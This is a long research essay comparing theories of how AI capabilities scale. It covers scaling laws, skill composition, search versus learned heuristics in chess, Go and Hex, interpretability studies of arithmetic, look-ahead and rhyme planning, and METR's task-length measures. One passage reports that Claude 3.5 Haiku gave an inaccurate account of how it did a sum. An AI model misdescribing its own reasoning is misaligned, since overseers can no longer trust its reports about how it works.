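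Skills may not be as indivisible as the quantization model assumes. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built up internal features before they suddenly mastered a task. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports the quantization model by deriving a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but it suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. Sudden steps do occur in real language models, however. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues that split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average.

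The best quantitative support for the skills account comes from training on limited data. The standard Chinchilla scaling formula adds one term for model size to another for data, which implies that extra data helps small and large models equally. On the skills account, a small model with no room for more skills should gain little from extra data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text and found that larger models did benefit more from extra data. A formula derived from the quantization model had about half the typical error of the Chinchilla formula (0.013 against 0.027), even though it had one fewer fitted parameter.

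Xu and colleagues reduced the error to 0.008 by adding a number that controls how sharply the limit set by model size gives way to the limit set by data. They chose that number to fit the results, so the best formula isn't quite the one the theory implies. Their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. Also, any theory in which a shortage of either resource wastes the other would predict something similar.

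### When skills combine

In the quantization model, a network improves only by learning more of the skills on the list. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) argues that competence can grow faster than the list of learned skills, because skills combine. Its example is a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To work out who "they" are, a reader has to understand pronouns, causes and what can happen at demonstrations. The theory assumes that understanding any passage requires a random set of skills, and that a model's avoidable loss closely tracks its mistakes on multiple-choice questions about the passages.

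A small fall in total loss can be a large fall in avoidable loss. The Chinchilla formula, with N for parameters and D for fragments of training text, is

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion fragments, this gives a loss of 1.86, of which only 0.25 is avoidable. If both quantities increase tenfold, the loss falls by about 7%, to 1.73, and the avoidable part halves to 0.12.

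Suppose that the share of passages on which a model makes a mistake also halves, from 10% to 5%. If the passages are then joined in random pairs, at most 10% of the joined passages contain a mistake, the same share as for single passages before the increase. Each joined passage needs twice as many skills, which can be grouped into as many pairs as a single passage has skills. The theory therefore now guarantees the same level of competence for pairs of skills as it did for single skills before the increase. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four, and another to sets of eight.

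Ten thousand skills form about 50 million pairs and more than 400 trillion sets of four, far too many for the training text to cover. A model that is competent on even a tenth of the sets of four must be handling combinations it has never seen. This is the best answer defenders of the heuristics picture have to the argument that hard tasks need action sequences that training never reinforced.

Arora and Goyal take the scaling law as given and don't explain how a network combines skills. A planner would be one way to combine them. Arora and Goyal's guarantee applies only to combinations that occur at random in the kind of text the model trained on, and they say their measure of competence doesn't cover what happens when the kind of text changes. This measure is also an average over passages. A year-long research project differs from a passage that needs many skills at once, because an early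 mistake changes what has to be done later.

### Other routes to the same curve

The quantization model isn't the only explanation for power laws in loss. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived one for data without assuming any skills. Words close together in a text are strongly related, and the relation weakens with distance, roughly as 1/n^β for words n places apart. A model that learns from P fragments of text can't distinguish a relation from chance if it is weaker than about 1/√P. The model can therefore make use of words up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Seeing further back reduces the uncertainty about the next word, and the part that more context could still remove falls as 1/n^γ. Putting these together gives

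remaining loss ∝ 1/P^(γ/(2β))

Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1. A hundredfold increase in data then lets the model use words ten times as far back. Cagnetta and colleagues measured a γ of about 0.33 for a collection of short stories, so the remaining loss would fall to about 47% of its previous value. With the measured β and γ, the formula closely matched the learning curves of two kinds of transformer, on the stories and on Wikipedia articles. The formula has no parameters left to adjust, so this is a more demanding test than the quantization model has passed on real text. However, it covers only scaling with data, and only in small models.

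Power-law scaling may also come from how networks store what they learn. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called *superposition*. Two random directions in a space with m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width of a network halves this kind of interference. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by a different Liu and colleagues, who showed that superposition can produce a power law even when the features in the data don't follow one. They also cite Barkeshli and colleagues (2026), who found power laws in networks trained on random walks, data with no explicit power law.

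These accounts may be compatible. Learning to use words further back could itself consist of learning thousands of separate skills. Cagnetta and colleagues also list proofs that the quantization account is right for a few simple systems. But since such different mechanisms lead to the same curve, we can't infer from the curve which mechanism produced it, or whether the network contains a planner.

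A smooth curve doesn't rule out a ceiling either. Scaling formulas include a constant for unavoidable loss (1.61 in the Chinchilla formula), which researchers estimate from the curve. If a network could never learn a tenth of the skills, the loss from those skills would become part of the constant, and the curve would look no different. Arora and Goyal point out that no one can tell from text alone how much of a model's loss is unavoidable, because that depends on how well people could have predicted the same words.

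Loss also weighs skills by how often they help predict text, which can be very different from how much they matter. In the earlier example, all the skills after the 10,000th account for 0.8% of predictions, and the ability to design a good experiment could easily be among them. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue from diminishing returns that cheap models will eventually come close to the best ones, because bigger models are only mastering rarer and rarer skills. They are less sure that this holds once developers use reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which change what models learn from. The millionth most common skill in web text might be the third most common in a set of practice problems. If developers can keep making valuable skills more common in the training data, they can avoid much of the diminishing return.

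### What each position predicts

None of the three positions comes with a full set of forecasts, so the table below is partly a reconstruction.

| | Heuristics picture | Unified-planner picture | Stall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Smooth on average, with sudden gains in single skills | Smooth or sudden, perhaps faster once a planner takes over | Gains shrink, then stop short of general intelligence |
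| Unevenness across tasks | Lasts, with weak spots where examples are scarce | Shrinks as the planner handles more tasks | Lasts, with unfamiliar tasks staying weak |
| Transfer | Mostly between tasks that share skills | Broad, including to tasks without examples | Little beyond familiar tasks |
| Dependence on data coverage | High; gains follow the data | Lower; needs facts about a field but few examples of each task | High; gains end where the data does |

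The heuristics picture and the stall view differ mainly in the first row, so the long-run trend is the best way to decide between them. The trend is much less useful for deciding between heuristics and a planner, because Ruthenis allows that a planner could form unnoticed. Transfer and dependence on data matter more for that comparison, but some transfer is compatible with separate skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites a finding by Michaud and colleagues that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

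### The record so far

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives 125.8 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 142.3 for o1, released in December 2024. *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives 167 for the model of that name. The best score therefore rose by about 16 points in the first 21 months and by about 25 in the next 21. Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024, and its September 2026 analysis of the trend puts growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

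This is hard to reconcile with the stall view, at least for the abilities that benchmarks measure. A stall could still come later, or could already exist in work that no benchmark covers. The acceleration could fit either a planner or an accumulation of skills, because developers began training models to reason at length in 2024, and a better way of adding skills would also speed up accumulation. Equal steps on the index also needn't be equal gains in ability.

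*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant common factor in a large collection of benchmark results appeared to be a proxy for model size. This is a reason to doubt that the factor reflects a single general ability, even though one number summarises so many benchmarks. A bigger model would do better on nearly every test whether it was a planner or had a larger collection of separate skills, so the common factor doesn't distinguish between the two.

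More detailed tests show very uneven progress. For *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote more than 3,000 new problems, each of which calls for one of 27 algorithms. The algorithms search for solutions in different ways. Suppose you have to make 6 cents with as few coins as possible, from coins worth 1, 3 and 4 cents. A greedy algorithm takes the biggest coin that fits at each step and ends up with 4 + 1 + 1. Dynamic programming first works out the best answer for every smaller amount, and finds 3 + 3.

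DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, one of the strongest models in the test, scored 92% on algorithms that involve no optimisation, 69% on those that choose the best next step, and 49% on those that optimise the whole solution. From the 4-billion to the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, scores more than doubled on the next-step algorithms but barely improved on the whole-solution ones. Sun and colleagues attribute the uneven results to training on problems and their solutions, which doesn't show a model why a solution has the form it does.

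The heuristics picture predicts unevenness like this, and the weak spot is in tasks that require comparing whole solutions, where a planner should have the biggest advantage. But people also find it harder to optimise a whole solution, so the pattern could just reflect difficulty. Reversals between models are more informative, because no single scale of difficulty explains them, though differences in training might. On one of the structurally simpler algorithms, Grok 4 scored 96% and Gemini 3 Pro 48%, while on another in the same category Gemini 3 Pro led by 95% to 66%. (Six of the nine models listed scored between 48% and 50% on the first of these algorithms, so half of its questions may have had some quirk.) These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well have filled some of the gaps.

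Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that progress became more laborious once developers had used nearly all the open text on the web. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a corner of healthcare, researchers find or generate a lot of data about it, clean it and remove duplicates. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. People generalise much more widely from far less practice, and Ng thinks we don't yet understand all the reasons.

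Ng nevertheless expects rapid progress to continue, through piecemeal additions and the limited generalisation that models do show. His account fits the heuristics picture better than either of the others, because he expects gains to follow the data but sees no point at which they must stop. It also suggests that progress could slow because someone has to notice each gap and pay to fill it. Even if a model could learn every missing skill, this could become very expensive if many gaps remain and each is worth little by itself.

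## Whether trained networks rely on heuristics, search or both

Researchers can't determine from scaling curves whether a network contains a planner. Board games allow a more direct test, because researchers can switch off a program's search and measure how much worse it plays. For other systems, they have to look inside the network and trace how it produces an answer.

### Chess and Go without search

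The Go program AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore continuations before the program moves. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%, DeepMind rated the full program at 5,185 and the network alone at 3,055.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to build a chess player that doesn't search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To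 play, the transformer rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. Its rating against other programs on the same site was only 2299, perhaps partly because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

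Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. They tested both with and without search. (The figures without search are for the better of each program's two networks.)

| | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
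| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela | 2418 | 2858 | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | – | 95.4% | – |
| Stockfish, as used to label the data | – | 2711 | – | 99.8% |

Search adds more than 400 rating points to both AlphaZero and Leela. Yet Leela without search comes within about 50 points of AlphaZero with it, so a better network can make up for most of what search adds to a weaker one. The programs differ in their training and in the information they get about earlier moves, so small gaps between them don't mean much.

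The transformer remains about 400 points behind Stockfish, the engine that labeled its training data, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether more scaling would close the gap. Its heuristics also came from a planner, since Stockfish produced those labels by searching. The experiment shows that a network can store much of what a search discovers, but not that it could have acquired the same heuristics without search. Most jobs have no equivalent of Stockfish to label the data.

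The transformer could also draw games it had practically won. When it was winning easily, it gave several moves the top rating and had no record of which plan it had been following, so it could start on one forced checkmate and then switch to another. Soares's argument that finishing a long task takes a steady target applies here on a small scale. But a rule preferring shorter checkmates would probably have solved most of the problem without giving the program any lasting goal.

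### How much training replaces how much search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search during play can be replaced by additional training. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, with boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well using about a fifteenth as much computation during play. This trade-off continued until the program was looking at only a single position.

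Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, because search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve choices across all of them. But a program is trained once and searches at every move. Suppose training takes T units of compute and all the searching the program will ever do takes S. Using ten times as much compute for training reduces the search needed to S/15, so the total changes from T + S to 10T + S/15. The new total is lower whenever S is more than about 9.6 times T.

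This affects resource use, one of the five candidate limits on heuristics. In Hex there is no level of skill at which heuristics stop being worthwhile and a planner must take over. The best mix of heuristics and search depends on how often the program will use what it learns. A model that answers the same kinds of question for millions of people should rely mainly on heuristics, while a problem that comes up only once is a better candidate for search. Original research involves many one-off problems, so the unified-planner picture could still be right about research, the work most central to that picture.

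The exchange rate between training and search may not apply far beyond Hex, where a computer can simulate every move exactly and the best programs played perfectly even on the largest board. AlphaZero also searches before each move of its practice games, so its training consists largely of search, and more training partly means searching earlier. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength also rises predictably with computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but these too are board games with exact rules.

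Another of Jones's results fits the heuristics picture well. A program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. The odds are the same in a contest where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that each program may have a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, and that the program that picks the better strategy wins. He also says the similarity in odds may be a coincidence. He looked for sudden jumps in performance, which might have indicated that a network had made a key discovery, and found none.

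### Two ways to do arithmetic

Researchers can study how a network reaches an answer by switching off a few of its internal units, called neurons, or by replacing those neurons' activity with their activity on a different question. If the answer changes, those neurons were probably contributing to it.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used these methods on four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to complete calculations such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers accounted for most of the model's performance on each operation. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of these neurons as implementing simple heuristics. One neuron, for example, responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range slightly more likely.

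Rules this crude can still combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three. The model solves most of the roughly half a million addition problems with totals up to 1,000 using about 3,200 important neurons, so it isn't looking up each answer in a table.

Switching off the neurons for one kind of heuristic reduced accuracy on the sums it applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and had less effect on other sums. The sums the model got wrong had slightly more relevant heuristics on average than those it got right, but these gave less total support to the right answer, so a lack of relevant heuristics usually wasn't the cause of the error. In Pythia, one of the other models, similar heuristics already accounted for most of its performance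 early in training, and there was no sign that they had replaced a more general method.

Anthropic found something similar in 2025 when its researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the textbook method of carrying the one. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how it works inside.

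A much smaller network learned a truly general method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 makes 2. Their network used a clock with 113 hours. It represented each number as an angle and added the angles using the identity

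cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

where w sets how fast the angle changes from one number to the next. The network then gave each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. If w is one full turn divided by 113, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, which is very close. The network therefore used several values of w and added the scores, so that wrong answers with a high score at one value usually had a low one at another.

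At first the network only memorised its training examples, but later it suddenly became accurate on new sums, an effect called *grokking*. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes how the general method had been developing smoothly for some time before that. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the general method. A network can therefore contain a general procedure before its accuracy on new examples improves.

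Later work has partly confirmed that networks naturally learn this method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image-generating network. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that networks trained with different settings can develop different internal mechanisms, although, according to its title, one abstract algorithm underlies them all.

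*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about calling something a bag of heuristics. Networks that learned to multiply on a clock had seemed to use a method with no clear structure, because researchers had analysed them with mathematical tools suited to addition. Tools suited to multiplication revealed a simple method, in which the networks turned multiplication into addition. On a seven-hour clock, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5 on that clock.

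I think Nikankin and colleagues are probably right that models like Llama that answer at once do arithmetic with heuristics rather than an unfamiliar general method, because the models they studied make kinds of mistakes that a general method wouldn't. They admit that they defined the categories of heuristic themselves, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. The modular-addition network had only 113 × 113 = 12,769 problems to learn and no other task, whereas a language model has to do much more than arithmetic, and an approximate method may be good enough for most of the sums that appear in text.

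Neither network is a planner. The one that adds on a clock follows a general procedure, but it doesn't choose between actions by predicting their results. Evidence that networks can learn general procedures weakens the stall view but gives little support to the idea that they become planners.

Simple heuristics also account for much of how models predict ordinary text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) studied models with up to 12 billion parameters. Three simple measures could explain up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. Larger models moved further away from the simplest of these patterns as they trained. The unexplained variation could also matter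 a great deal, because a model can predict nearly all the words in a proof from familiar phrases and still need something else to predict the few words the proof depends on.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's network looks ahead even when its external search is off. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on a different square. A player could choose the knight move because it resembles other good sacrifices or because the rook move will follow.

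The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. Leela's network processes each square of the board separately, so they could interfere with one square at a time. Disturbing the square that White's second move would go to made the network less likely to choose the correct first move, on average by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Disturbing any other square that wasn't directly involved had an effect equivalent to at most a fall from 50% to about 37%. A simple classifier could also read White's second move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

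These puzzles were unusually difficult, so the experiment doesn't show that Leela looks ahead in every position. Jenner and colleagues also tested only whether it follows a single line of play, not whether it compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of moves up to seven turns ahead (counting both players' turns), although the signs were faint at that distance. In puzzles with two good continuations, disturbing the squares for one often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it was considering both.

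Cruz also found that the machinery varied with the type of position. One component was very important when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, but mattered much less in other cases. Some components behaved differently when checkmate was near. So Leela seems to plan, but partly with specialised components that work in particular kinds of situation. This looks more like Turner's account, in which learned rules start and stop local searches, than like a single general planner.

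Planning doesn't always determine what the network does, either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would make after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers replaced the correct move, usually a sacrifice, with a safer one.

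Sandmann and colleagues then made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 519 more but lost 129, so the preference for safety is sometimes useful even in puzzles, and presumably more so in ordinary games. Ruthenis had suggested that heuristics could overrule a planner so often that nobody would notice it. Leela is a modest example of this, but it also shows that researchers can detect such a planner if they know what to look for.

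The result also counts against the idea that a planner will naturally take control of the heuristics around it. Both developed in the same training, and a general preference for safety often overrode the planning. The full program recovers most of the lost moves with enough time for external search, so the balance between heuristics and planning depends on how much planning the system can do.

Leela's network learned from the results of a search, so it may not be surprising that it looks ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network built without a search or a model of its environment. It played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck after one bad push. They found plans inside the network for where the boxes would go, and changing these plans changed what the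 network did. Its method resembled a search that works from both ends of a route at once. The plans appeared in training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computing time.

This is good evidence against the stall view's assumption that training of this kind yields only shallow responses. Yudkowsky would also predict this result, since planning helps a lot in Sokoban. But the network learned to plan in one small world, and we can't tell from this result whether its method would work in any other.

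### A maze with two destinations

The studies of chess and arithmetic are mostly about competence. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner and colleagues looked for context-bound drives. Their network had learned to reach cheese in mazes where it was always near the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

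They used three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese from the point where the two routes divided, to predict which route it would choose, and were right 82.4% of the time. Always predicting the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the distances eliminated a little over a third of the errors. Turner had expected networks to learn several influences of this kind and to act on each competently in the right circumstances.

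The result is strong evidence that training for one outcome needn't leave a network with one target, but weaker evidence that the network has no unified goal. If the network valued both the cheese and the corner and weighed that value against distance, its choice would depend on how far away each was, even if its ranking of the options never changed. A better test would vary something that doesn't affect how hard either destination is to reach or how much it is valued, such as the colour of the walls. If that changed where the network went, a fixed ranking would be a poor explanation.

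### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a simple test of planning in language models. To end the second line naturally, a writer has to choose a rhyme early enough to build the line around it. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". Before writing any of the second line, the model represented the word "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of an unrelated word, the model often wrote a sensible line that led up to it.

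Studies suggest that the ability to plan rhymes in advance varies considerably between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that changing Gemma2 9B's internal activity at the line break could determine the sound of the next rhyme, but the same technique didn't work on Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced rhymes in models from the Qwen-3 family. The larger ones had an understandable mechanism for rhyming, but they began the second line with little planning. About halfway through that line, components that respond near the end of a line of poetry became active and led the model to a rhyme.

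*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyme from a model's internal activity. The classifiers worked better at the line break than at the first word of the next line, and this difference generally grew with model size. In the Gemma-3 family, the difference rose from 0.11 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 for the 27-billion-parameter model. This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's intervention, because a classifier could predict the rhyme from information the model doesn't use.

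A heuristic such as "after a line ending in *night*, prepare words that sound like it" could explain some of these results, because preparing a sound doesn't require choosing words for where they will lead. Anthropic's results with inserted words are harder to explain this way, because the model changed the middle of the line to suit the ending. But planning eight words ahead is very different from planning a research project, and the heuristics picture is compatible with short plans triggered by familiar situations.

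### Search and heuristics in the same system

These results make it hard to sort systems into those that search and those that rely on heuristics. Leela's network looks ahead even with its search switched off, and the Sokoban network learned to search without a built-in search algorithm. Programs that do search also rely on heuristics. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so there are about 810,000 ways to play the next four moves. AlphaZero ran only 400 simulations per move in the tournament, and it could play well with so few because its network had learned which moves to ignore.

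Even a clear definition of a planner leaves borderline cases. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues predicts the result of each legal move and picks the best, so it counts as a planner that looks one move ahead, although each prediction comes from a network trained to copy the results of another program's search. The dispute depends more on whether a system can work out consequences in situations where its learned estimates are poor.

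The strongest evidence against the competence claim would be a single planning mechanism that a large model used for many unrelated kinds of work. If disabling it did not affect the model's performance on routine tasks but ruined it on unfamiliar problems in programming, chemistry and negotiation, separate heuristics would be a poor explanation of how the model solved those problems. None of the published language model studies described here found anything close to this.

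It would count against the unified-planner picture if a model did well at long, unfamiliar projects using different mechanisms for each kind of situation, as Leela partly does in chess. If researchers instead found a shared planner whose objective changed with the context, that would support the picture's claim about competence but undermine its claim about goals. It would count against the stall view if a broad model, trained by present methods, learned general procedures that kept working far outside its training data. The modular-addition network refutes only the most extreme version of that view, because its whole task consists of 12,769 sums.

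The three positions aren't equally easy to refute in this way. If researchers fail to find a planner in a model, they may have used the wrong tools, as happened with multiplication on a clock. If they find one and can switch it off, they have much stronger evidence that the model plans.

### What reasoning models are doing

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and often backtrack after a mistake. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to Leela. The language model suggests which steps to try, much as Leela's network suggests moves, and it searches through possible lines of thought by writing them out. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful lines easier to find next time.

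On one reading, a model that reasons in text is applying heuristics over and over. The same network produces every fragment of text, and the habit of writing "let me check that" is a learned response to certain intermediate results. Nothing outside the network keeps a list of options or guarantees that the model will consider the important ones. A model could have thousands of these habits, each useful for the kinds of problem that shaped it, and look like a general reasoner on any problem that called for a mixture of them. Whether reinforcement learning creates such habits or only makes existing ones more common is a separate question.

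On the other reading, the whole process is planning even if each step only applies a heuristic, just as a computer can play chess even though each of its circuits only switches on and off. A model that writes down two approaches, predicts where each will lead and chooses the better one is comparing outcomes, and it can do this for a combination of steps that training never reinforced. Its planning is also more general than Leela's, because it can use the same written procedure for a proof, a travel itinerary or a broken program.

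I think the second reading is right about what such a model does, but the first is more useful for predicting where it may fail. A search has to recognise a good answer as well as produce one. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of finding the solution at least once in 50 independent attempts. But if it accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in ten, the first answer it accepts will be correct only about 34% of the time. If it accepts only one wrong answer in a hundred, the figure rises to 84%. More attempts don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct, because they produce more wrong answers for the model to accept as well as more right ones.

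In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can check the model's solutions. Elsewhere the model often has to rely on its own learned judgement, which is a heuristic, like the classifier in Belrose and Pope's hospital example. That judgement can limit how well even an entirely general planner performs, though training can raise the limit where feedback is available.

The written steps won't settle which reading is better, because they may not match how the model reached its answer. Claude, for example, described carrying the one when it had added the numbers a different way. A more informative test is to give a model extra time on problems in a field where it has had little practice. If it has a general ability to plan and catch its own errors, the extra time should help there too. If it has mostly learned what mistakes look like in mathematics and code, the extra time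 should help less as the problems become less like mathematics and code.

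## Long tasks and unfamiliar problems as tests of a limit

A model that plans in writing can still fail at a long task because it makes too many mistakes, or at an unfamiliar one because nothing it has learned applies. The first is a failure of composition and the second of novelty, two of the five ways heuristics could reach a limit. Researchers have tested both since 2025.

### How reliability turns into task length

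If every step succeeds with probability p and nothing corrects a mistake, a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The chance of success falls to a half at

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

which gives the earlier figures of 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes feasible tasks ten times as long. Going from 99% to 99.5% would barely show up on a test of single steps, yet it doubles the length.

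*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that progress on short questions can look slow while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially. LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula can support both conclusions because it does not specify whether the error rate will keep falling.

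Sinha and colleagues also measured how long models can follow a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

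The models also made more errors later on when the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to include wrong totals, and larger models were just as susceptible. The formula therefore overestimates how well these models do on long tasks, because their error rate rises as they go. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering didn't make more errors, even when every earlier total was wrong.

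Reasoning models could also handle many more words in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result is equivalent to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

This result is evidence against the view that compounding errors would stop language models, and it is what we would expect on the heuristics picture if more training makes each step more reliable. It says little about the unified-planner picture, because the models didn't have to plan. The task is also unusually easy, since each step has only one sensible action and a model can add up parts of a long list separately.

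Outside such a task, a model can often repair its mistakes. With an error rate of e, of which the model catches and repairs a share c, the formula becomes approximately

n = 0.69 / (e × (1 − c))

A model that repairs 99% of its errors can therefore complete tasks a hundred times as long as it could without repairs. However, if it cannot recognise 2% of its errors, checking can make its tasks at most fifty times as long. The composition limit then depends on how well the model judges its own work.

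### An agent's half-life

Real work doesn't come in countable steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The agent usually works much faster than people do.

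Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of the results. On this account, each agent has a *constant hazard*, meaning the same chance of failing for every minute a human would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

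A constant hazard implies that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He thought the fit suggested that tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the task, and that agents aren't very good at recovering from mistakes.

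People's success rates fell more slowly. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes. But the human curve also combines people of different ability, and by twelve hours most of the remaining successes may come from the most able people.

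### One model with two very different horizons

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, didn't fit Ord's model. Its 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant hazard would put its 80% horizon at about an hour and a half, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

Part of the gap may arise because METR fits each model's results with an S-shaped curve that has only two adjustable numbers, position and steepness. If a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the curve flattens, which can move the 80% point towards shorter tasks even if the model does no worse on them. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors confirmed this in a January note (METR, 2026) and said the 80% horizon isn't fully independent evidence.

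The fit also relied on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most at the time, and suggests that Opus 4.5 benefited from its results on even longer tasks. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the true value were near the bottom of that range, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would be unremarkable.

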